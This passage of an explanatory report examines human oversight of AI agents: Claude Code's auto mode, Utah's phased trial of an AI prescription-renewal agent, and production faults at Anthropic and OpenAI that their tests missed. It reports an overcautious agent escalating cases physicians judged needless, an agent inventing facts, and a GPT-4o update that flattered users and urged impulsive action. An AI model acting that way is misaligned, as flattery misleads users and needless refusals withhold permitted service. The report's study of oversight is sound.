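Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for Team customers. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August that auto mode had become the default that day for users who hadn't chosen another setting. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Unattended sessions still start in manual mode, as do sessions in organisations configured for US health-privacy law.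 In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The Gusto engineer does this and told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens", although the law may divide responsibility differently. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

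This advice seems to conflict with the tester study, in which human review caught little. It makes sense only if people review high-stakes changes more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts, and high stakes alone don't ensure that. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that, for six of seven types of action, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than other developers did.

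People still supervise agents in other ways. dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works well when an agent goes wrong over several minutes, but it is too slow to stop a single command that deletes a database in a second.

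For such commands, a developer can leave auto mode on and add a rule that always forces a prompt, for example before a deployment. A developer who sees two prompts a day instead of two hundred has more time to read each one, though Yan's results suggest that fewer prompts may not be enough. Showing the reviewer what the command would change would probably also help. In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show code changes line by line, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without a close look. These developers may simply be more careful, but a diff also gives them something specific to check.

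## Staged rollout: Utah's trial of prescription renewals by an AI agent

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users on a single day. An organisation can instead withdraw human review in steps, taking each step only if the previous one went well. Utah is trying this with an agent that renews prescriptions, where a mistake can injure a patient and the injury may take months to appear.

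### How software companies release in steps

Engineers often start by running a new system in shadow mode, which means it runs unseen alongside the old process. In a shop, for example, clerks would keep deciding refunds while the agent decided the same cases, but only the clerks' decisions would take effect. The developers could then compare the two sets of decisions without risk to customers.

In the next step, a canary release, the agent handles a small share of real requests. The name comes from the birds that warned coal miners of gas. Suppose a shop has 10,000 refund requests a day and the agent gets 2% of them wrong. If it handles only 1% of requests, it makes two errors a day instead of 200. The developers widen the release to perhaps 5%, then 25%, then all requests, as long as errors and complaints stay below limits they set beforehand.

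If the new version exceeds a limit, operators return to the old one. This rollback prevents further errors but doesn't undo earlier ones. Although a shop can ask for its money back after an error, a patient who has already taken a pill can't reverse that.

A rollout can vary the number of people the system reaches and the share of its work that humans check, and Utah's trial mainly varies the share that humans check.

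### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Doctronic is a startup whose AI health assistant answers medical questions. Its contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), is titled a draft, but both parties signed it in October 2025. The state made the contract public in January 2026 with the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Under a "regulatory sandbox" law, Utah can suspend certain rules for a limited time to let a company test a product. A renewal costs the patient $4, compared with $39 for a video visit with one of Doctronic's physicians.

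The agreement lays down these steps:

1. An outside identity service confirms who the patient is.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and compares the name with the patient's identity.
3. The system looks up the patient in Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
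4. The agent asks about the condition, whether the drug is working, side effects, symptoms, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due.
5. The agent applies clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to the patient's pharmacy or passes the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

The first three steps compare the request with records that the patient can't easily change, but the fourth depends heavily on what the patient remembers and chooses to mention. A patient who takes the blood thinner apixaban might forget to mention the ibuprofen they buy without a prescription, although the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that Alan Smith, who chairs the board, raised this problem in May. An agent can only interpret the history it receives, and patients also leave things out on purpose.

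The agent can renew 192 drugs, including antidepressants, blood thinners and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. It can't handle controlled substances, start a new drug or change a treatment plan. Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, and the patient has to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

The agent must escalate a case that falls outside the guidelines, contains conflicting information or suggests a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. But if the software can't read the label or match the name, the patient gets only an apology and an email address for technical support, so some failed requests never reach a physician.

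### The three phases

Physician review shrinks as more patients use the system:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase three, Doctronic must also analyse the escalated cases every quarter. A model grader reviews all conversations throughout.

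Published accounts disagree about the first threshold. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, gives it as 250 patients. This matches the signed agreement, which doesn't mention drug classes in this rule. A state spokesperson, in a MedPage Today report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026), described it as 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The drug list has nine classes, so that rule would require 2,250 reviews before phase two could start for every drug. The agreement lets the office's director amend the plan in writing, so the state may have adopted the stricter rule later.

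Under the agreement, physicians review every case in phase two, and sampling starts only in phase three. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases. The difference matters because phase two is the first in which the agent's decisions take effect without a physician's approval.

It also means that the trial saves little physician time before phase three. Phase two makes renewals faster, but a physician still reads each one. In phase three, if the agent still escalated 28% of requests, as it did early in the trial, physicians would read 280 escalated cases out of every 1,000 requests, plus 36 to 72 of the 720 renewals, or about a third of the total.

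Sampling can find a common fault quickly but not a rare one. Suppose the agent issues 1,000 renewals a month and two of them are dangerous. A 5% sample has about a 10% chance of including at least one of them. Over a year, with 24 dangerous renewals, the chance rises to 71%, but the sample would still miss most of them.

The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the agent and how often pharmacists escalate a renewal, but it doesn't set a pass mark for any of these measures. If the state chooses its limits only after seeing the results, it could justify almost any decision to expand the rollout.

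### The first five months

The state published results in May. Fierce Healthcare reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the rest, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Physicians considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and the others too cautious.

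Converted to 1,000 requests, these percentages give:

| Agent's decision | Physicians' verdict | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved | 22 |
| Escalate | Appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | Too cautious | 87 |

The actual number of cases was smaller. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size, so readers can't calculate a margin of error for the percentages. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

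Doctronic has publicly cited the 97% figure as its rate of agreement with human doctors, but 91% is the better measure of how often a physician agreed. Only cases in which the first physician objected went to a second, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If a second physician had also read the 655 cases the first approved and objected to 9% of them, only 83% of the recommended renewals would have had approval from both.

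*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the agent as often as with each other. The comparison is sensible because two competent physicians can disagree about whether a patient needs a blood test before a renewal. But the physicians judged each case on the information the agent had gathered. If a patient never mentioned taking ibuprofen, the agent and both physicians could agree on the same unsafe renewal.

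The physicians also reviewed the agent's recommendation, whereas in shadow mode they would have decided without seeing it. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and a physician who reads one reasonable renewal after another may also become less careful. Doctronic's reviewers did question 9% of the renewals, but a blind comparison on even 50 cases would help to show whether the agent's recommendation influenced them.

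Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident as of around April, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in each disagreement as none, minor, or minor to moderate. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, which the office considered unlikely to harm ordinary patients. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had left most measurements of them for later phases.

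### The trial by December 2026

Seven months after the launch, around August, the trial was still in phase one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported in July that Doctronic expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. The state had started an independent review by then, but Fierce Healthcare's account includes no findings from it.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites later figures, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. The agent completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests patients made from January to September, or about a quarter at most. The service has therefore automated much less of the work than the 72% in the May results suggests. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because some patients may have given up or failed the identity or label checks before the agent could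 make a recommendation.

The agreement was set to run for 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to a year. On 1 December, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the trial as still running under its agreement, so the state has presumably extended it.

Utah has widened its programme to other companies. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI alongside Doctronic's. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new pilots include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. The Stanford law professor Michelle Mello had warned of this kind of expansion in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, although she considers most of the drugs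 in Doctronic's pilot low-risk. Good results with renewals would be little evidence that an agent can diagnose a skin condition.

### What a phase without harm can show

Suppose physicians review n cases and find no harmful error. If the true rate of harmful errors is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this is

(1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

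p ≈ 3/n.

| Cases without a harmful error | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 250 (phase one) | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Even if the agent made no harmful errors in the first two phases, its true rate could still be one in about 420 renewals. At that rate, a service handling a million renewals a year would make about 2,400 harmful errors annually, compared with 100 at a rate of 1 in 10,000. The agent completed fewer than 67 renewals a month up to September. At that pace, 30,000 renewals would take more than 37 years.

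The bound also depends on what counts as an error. In phase one, a physician can stop a bad renewal before the patient gets it, so an absence of injured patients reflects the work of both the agent and the physician. To evaluate the agent alone, the state has to count the bad recommendations that physicians stopped. Only phase two, with 1,000 patients, would test what happens when the agent's decisions take effect before a physician reviews them. If no errors are found in that phase, the bound is 0.3%.

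Harm may also appear too late, after the trial has moved to its next phase. For example, a patient might take an unsuitable dose for 90 days and develop kidney damage months later. The patient may then see a local doctor who never contacts Doctronic, and the agreement requires the company to report only the adverse outcomes it becomes aware of.

If only a share d of harmful errors comes to light, a clean record limits p × d rather than p, so the upper bound on p becomes 3/(n × d). With d = 20%, 1,250 clean cases give the same bound as 250 would if every harmful error came to light. Nobody knows d for this trial. Doctronic could estimate it by contacting a random sample of patients after three and six months and, with their consent, checking their hospital records.

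The calculation treats all renewals as alike, but 250 patients spread over 192 drugs average little more than one patient per drug. If ten of them took a blood thinner and none had a problem, the upper bound on the problem rate for blood thinners would still be about 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). The spokesperson's rule of 250 prescriptions per class would be a real improvement, but it could count the same patient more than once. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's two chief executives, reports that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, and an omission in one patient's history could affect all of that patient's renewals.

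The agent may also change during the trial. Adam Oskowitz, the other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had escalated too cautiously. This would save physicians' time, but the agent would probably also approve more cases it should have escalated. The earlier cases would be weaker evidence about the new version. The agreement counts patients regardless of which version served them, so a major change wouldn't automatically restart phase one.

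It would be unreasonable to demand 30,000 cases before every step. Physicians make mistakes with renewals too, and patients can be harmed when they run out of medicine while waiting for an appointment. Pavelle attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. A cheap service could prevent some of this harm even if it made occasional errors. But to weigh that benefit against the errors, the state would need the error rate of ordinary renewals and evidence that patients miss fewer doses with the service.

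Simulated patients could supply some of the missing cases. Doctronic could test the agent on thousands of invented histories, each with a known danger such as a drug interaction or an overdue blood test, and measure how often the agent misses it. This would cover rare drugs much faster than waiting for real patients, but it couldn't show how often real patients leave out the fact that would reveal a danger.

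### The medical board's objection

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the trial immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. The board argues that every refill requires a clinical decision, because the physician has to look for side effects and interactions, adjust the dose and check that the drug still works. Without this, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

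The state refused the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), which the Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the AI office signed jointly. The state argued mainly that a physician still reviewed every renewal in phase one, so the trial already met the usual standard of care. It added that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the trial at any time. It also criticised the letter's signatories, 11 of the board's 14 members, for acting outside a public meeting. The board ratified the letter unanimously at its May meeting, although two members explained why they hadn't signed it.

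The state's argument works for phase one but not for phase three, when physicians will no longer see most renewals. The board's argument has a weakness too, because clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, according to Doctronic's proposal. If that is normal practice, the agent's questions may be more thorough than the review they replace. A sample of ordinary renewals in Utah, with a record of what the clinician checked, would help settle this.

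The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, wrote to the board in June. It stated its concerns and urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight, but didn't repeat the call for suspension. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts told the Inquirer that they don't oppose AI prescribing in principle. They want such systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors, who train for years before getting a licence. The state's June slides include a similar idea, a "digital residency" under state monitoring, as one possible long-term model.

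The criticism had some effect. Mello had objected that no independent evaluation was planned, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. By June, the state had started one, removed a drug from the list and tightened the requirements for health records and continuity of care. The Utah Medical Board discussed a working group with the AI office at a special meeting that month, according to another set of its *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The office's director later said the group had been formed. One board member, James Sutton, complained that the state had started by asking how to do this rather than whether to.

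In November, the AI office posted a draft law under which "meaningful review" would require a clinician to evaluate each output before it reaches the patient, according to Nonalgorithmic. Checking outputs afterwards, as in phase two, or checking only a sample, as in phase three, wouldn't count. The draft would still permit both, but only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's.

### Liability under the agreement

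Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement, Doctronic is fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service, and harmed patients keep every legal remedy against the company. Doctronic must also protect the AI office and the licensing division from claims arising from its work in the trial.

The state gives up mainly professional enforcement. As long as Doctronic follows the agreement, the licensing division won't pursue it for letting unlicensed software authorise renewals. It also won't discipline a clinician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. This protection doesn't seem to cover a physician who reviews a case and makes a poor decision. Most renewals in phase three could therefore carry the name of a clinician who never saw the case and wouldn't face discipline for it.

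Mello noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm caused by the company's products, and the state's June slides list changes to the terms "to clarify liability". Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but Mello points out that courts have decided very few such claims.

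## Faults that tests missed and users reported

Nobody could read all the answers that Claude gives to its millions of users, so Anthropic depends on tests, measurements and complaints to notice when a change has made the answers worse. In September 2025 and April 2026, the company published detailed accounts of faults that its tests had missed and its users had noticed.

### Three faults in the servers

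Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults from August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers meant for much longer inputs, which gave worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers accidentally raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

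About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix on its own platforms by 16 September. Misrouting was rare for customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

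The second fault was a wrong setting introduced on some servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third began on 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates). A language model computes a probability for each possible next token and picks among the most likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its code for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, and added a workaround. In August its engineers rewrote that code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on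 which operations had run before it, and even on whether the engineers had turned on debugging tools.

Anthropic reversed this change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September. On 9 September, it announced in its public status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two faults. Three days later it added that it had learned from user reports that the second fault had also affected Opus 3. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too.

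Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the models, and released changes to a small canary group first. It says the evaluations missed the faults because the results were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, an agent that writes a syntax error, sees the program crash and corrects the line still passes the task. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their complaints from the normal variation in feedback and didn't start investigating until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change.

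### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problems users reported in the spring of 2026 to the software around the model. The model and its servers worked normally, so programs that called the model directly were unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. Its evaluations had detected the effect of the change, slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. When users complained, it first made the setting easier to find, but most stayed on medium, and on 7 April it restored the higher default.

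On 26 March, Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code for users who return to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. A bug made it do this on every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent remembered less and less of why it had made its earlier choices. Users saw it repeat itself and pick odd tools.

This bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test, and daily use by Anthropic's staff. An experiment that ran only inside the company made it harder to reproduce, and an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed it in most command-line sessions. The investigation took over a week, and Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could also see the related code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.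 The result is encouraging, but a test on one known bug can't show how many false alarms a model reviewer would raise.

In the last change, released with Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Anthropic instructed the agent to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the agent's instructions to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with the limits in place, and the engineers removed them on 20 April.

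| Fault | Began | Ended | Published share | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 Aug 2025 | 4 Sept | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | Investigation after complaints |
| Stray characters | 25 Aug 2025 | 2 Sept | None | Investigation after complaints |
| Likeliest token dropped | 25 or 26 Aug 2025 | 4 Sept (Haiku 3.5), 12 Sept (Opus 3) | None | Investigation; user reports for Opus 3 |
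| Lower default effort | 4 Mar 2026 | 7 Apr | None | Complaints |
| Reasoning deleted every turn | 26 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr | None | Investigation after complaints |
| Word limits | 16 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr | None | Broader evaluation during the investigation |

All the figures come from Anthropic, which published percentages for only one of the six faults, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the other five did.

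### How an average hides a local fault

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of requests. A faulty server handles 2% of them, and its success rate falls to 50%. The overall rate is then

0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 50% = 89.2%,

a drop of only 0.8 points. To detect it, an engineer could compare n runs from before the fault with n runs from after it. If p is the average of the two success rates, the standard error of the difference between them is √(2p(1 − p)/n). A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real change, which requires the true difference d to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

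n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p) / d² ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d².

For the overall rate, p is about 0.90 and d is 0.008, so n = 16 × 0.09 / 0.000064 = 22,500 runs on each side. If the engineer instead compares the faulty server with the others, the rates are 50% and 90%, so p = 0.70, d = 0.40 and n = 16 × 0.21 / 0.16 = 21 runs on each side.

The second comparison needs so few runs partly because the engineer already knows which server to suspect. If the engineer had to check 50 servers, a 5% risk of a false alarm on each would produce two or three false alarms on average. Cutting that risk to 0.1% per server would take about 45 runs each, or 2,250 in total, which is still far fewer than 45,000.

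The same formula suggests why Anthropic's routing fault was so hard to see at first. Anthropic hasn't published how much worse the misrouted answers were. If their success rate also fell from 90% to 50%, detecting the fault in the overall rate would have taken about 140,000 runs on each side when it affected 0.8% of requests, and about 450 when it affected 16%.

Dividing the data helps only if the division separates the cases a bug affects from those it doesn't. The bug that deleted the agent's reasoning depended on whether a session had been idle for an hour, so comparing servers would not have revealed it. An evaluation that runs without a break would never have triggered it.

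The calculation also assumes that someone can grade every run, but live requests don't come with known correct answers. A program can still detect some faults without grading, for example by counting Thai characters in answers to English questions. Anthropic believes that the deleted reasoning also made sessions use up customers' limits faster, because Claude Code could no longer reuse stored input. Comparing usage per turn before and after an idle hour might therefore have exposed the bug without grading any answers.

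*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated a rise in complaints about its coding agent. Complaints had increased since mid-September 2025, but the main product metrics and the team's own use showed nothing wrong. The team trained statistical models to predict whether users would return, based on their software version, the time of day, the hardware that served them and other factors. It also ran evaluations on each type of hardware. The evaluations showed slight problems on some older machines. The user data gave this finding some support, and OpenAI removed the machines.

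### What complaints can prove

Users were right that they were getting worse results from Codex, but the Codex team found no single large fault, and much of the software hadn't deteriorated. One smaller fault made the agent switch languages mid-answer in less than 0.25% of sessions. Some of the decline came from changes in how people used Codex. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a summary, and evaluations confirmed that performance falls with each summary in a session. More sessions were becoming long enough to be summarized.

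According to the developer johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a security measure that ran whenever Codex started had been causing a fault since the release of 1 October 2025. OpenAI's team also missed this fault, which was still present when the company published its findings on 31 October. The developer reported the cause on 8 January 2026, with measurements and steps to reproduce the fault, and OpenAI had a fix the next day. One report this detailed can be more useful than thousands of complaints that the agent "feels worse".

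Users are less reliable at identifying causes. LeadDev reports that in the spring of 2026 many Claude Code users shared an analysis by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who argued that the agent no longer read files carefully before it acted. A member of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that one change the analysis relied on hid the model's reasoning from the screen but did not affect the reasoning itself. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) notes that symptoms varied widely depending on when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. The reports would have seemed contradictory to anyone who assumed a single cause.

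bcherny read five sessions that a user had submitted and checked the telemetry, which showed that the user had the high effort setting, so the lower default wasn't to blame. The model had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, such as a list of software packages, but had reasoned at length in the turns it got right. The suggested remedy was to force a fixed amount of reasoning. One user reported a huge improvement, but the user who had sent the sessions still got poor results. Anthropic's report of 23 April doesn't include this problem among its three causes, and five sessions are too few to show how common it was.

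Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company denies this and writes that it never intentionally degrades its models. However, it lowered the default effort intentionally, and this reduced the model's reasoning. Anthropic considers the change a trade-off, which it explained in the product and which users could reverse. Whether the change degraded the product depends on whether it is judged by the model itself or by what a typical user received.

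*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline after weeks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's early replies implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic gave its full explanation seven weeks after the first change. By then some users had cancelled, and others didn't believe that the three faults fully explained the decline.

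Outside measurements did little to settle the matter. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. Nolan lists what the team tracked, including defects and completed tasks, but doesn't explain how it combined them into one number. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode, another security company, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks. The much older Opus 4.1 had done so in 51%, which suggests a lasting weakness rather than a sudden decline.

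### An update that users liked

Users' approval can be misleading too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people. The case involved a chatbot's answers rather than an agent's actions, but it is relevant because OpenAI had to weigh automated tests and a trial on real users against human experts' doubts.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an updated model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the release, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in a live comparison with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off but didn't identify flattery as the problem, and none of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery. OpenAI trusted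 the users' positive signals and released the model.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

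The live trial was weak evidence that the testers were wrong, because it measured user ratings, which flattery improves. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trial used the same kind of rating. If people reward an answer for agreeing with them, training on their ratings produces a more agreeable model, which then does well in the trial. More participants would have made the result more precise but no more informative about this problem.

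This doesn't mean that a tester with a bad feeling should always be able to stop a release. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, and without that number we can't tell how reliable their doubts are. But OpenAI could have asked the testers for examples of what felt wrong and tested the old and new versions on more cases like those, which would probably have taken days. Good results on those cases would have been a much better reason to overrule the testers than a good average score.

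### Reading users' conversations

To find out why an answer was bad, an engineer usually needs to read the conversation. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can do this, particularly if the user hasn't reported the conversation, and it names these restrictions as one reason the 2025 faults were hard to investigate. The restrictions protect people who discuss an illness with Claude or paste in their employer's code, but they may also make a fault last longer, and the same people may get worse answers in the meantime.

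Feedback commands ease the conflict because the user chooses what to send. During its investigation, OpenAI extended Codex's command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the machine that handled it. The engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

This kind of consent depends on users understanding what they are agreeing to. In the discussion of the five Claude Code sessions, one person was surprised that staff could read a session using its ID. Another replied, from memory, that using the feedback command was an exception to the privacy terms for business customers. Users would have to guess less if the command listed what it was about to send and who could read it.

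Reported conversations are also a biased sample, since they come from people who know about the command and are annoyed enough to use it. They can show what a fault looks like, but not how common it is. To measure how common it is, an operator can search the metadata of all sessions, such as which server answered, whether the session had been idle and how many tokens it used. In the Claude Code case, engineers would have needed to read only a few reported sessions to suspect that the idle hour was the cause, and could then have counted the affected sessions without reading any others.

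### Slower releases and better tests

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken versions, and promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also added pre-release tests for unexpected characters. These measures suit server faults, and they didn't prevent the 2026 faults, which arose in Claude Code itself. Anthropic doesn't say whether its continuous evaluations covered Claude Code at the time.

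In April 2026 Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the agent's instructions. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the agent less capable.

The word limits had already gone through weeks of testing, so waiting wouldn't have been enough to catch the problem. Broader evaluations found it. A gradual release also keeps some users on the old version, which lets engineers compare both versions on the same day. Anthropic introduced the word limits together with a new model, so a user who noticed worse code couldn't tell which was responsible. If some users of the new model had not had the limits, engineers could have compared the two groups. Assuming the 3% drop means three percentage points from a success rate of 80%,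 the formula requires about 3,000 graded runs in each group. Anthropic already used canary groups in 2025, but a group too small to supply that many runs would probably have missed this fault too.

OpenAI decided that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when the metrics look good. It added tests for flattery, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to announce even subtle changes. The Codex team moved all of OpenAI's employees to the set-up that customers use. It also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn a function on for some users and off for others, and planned to remove 80 more. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 versions of a product, and no test suite covers them all.

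Agents have since taken over part of the investigation. Rupture Brief Tech's *OpenAI Says Its Codex Agents Found the Cause of More Than 600* (2026) reports that Codex agents ran more than 1,700 investigations into ChatGPT slowdowns in just over three months and found the cause in over 600. They proposed about 400 fixes, of which OpenAI shipped about 15 exactly as written, and engineers still decide what to change. Slowdowns are easier to investigate because response time can be measured in milliseconds on every request. To investigate worse answers in the same way, agents would need a measurement that reliably falls when answers get worse, which the evaluations that Anthropic and OpenAI had relied on often didn't provide.

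## Who answers for an agent's action: logs, human oversight and liability

Anthropic and OpenAI mostly decided for themselves what to record about these faults and when to explain them. The European Union's AI Act will limit this discretion for companies whose AI systems it classes as high-risk, requiring them to keep logs and assign oversight to people with the power to intervene. These duties don't determine who compensates a person harmed by an agent, but a Canadian tribunal and the California legislature have dealt with part of that question.

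### Which agents the EU's rules cover

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the ordinary rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to them. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, or the deployer, which uses the system professionally.

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what its provider intends it to be used for. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and migration. Annex I covers AI in regulated products. A shop's refund agent and most coding agents probably fall outside both annexes. An agent that renews prescriptions could come under Annex I if EU law treats it as a medical device.

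None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for Annex III would have applied. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the Annex III rules and 2 August 2028 for the Annex I rules.

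The rules cover agents already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private employer could therefore start using a screening agent in November 2027 and stay outside the rules for years, as long as its design didn't change significantly. Developers often replace an agent's underlying model within that time, but the article doesn't specify whether a new model counts as a significant change.

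### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose 600 people apply for a job. An agent copies the information from their CVs into a database, checks their professional licences against an official register and scores each applicant. It then invites the top 20 to interviews and rejects the other 580.

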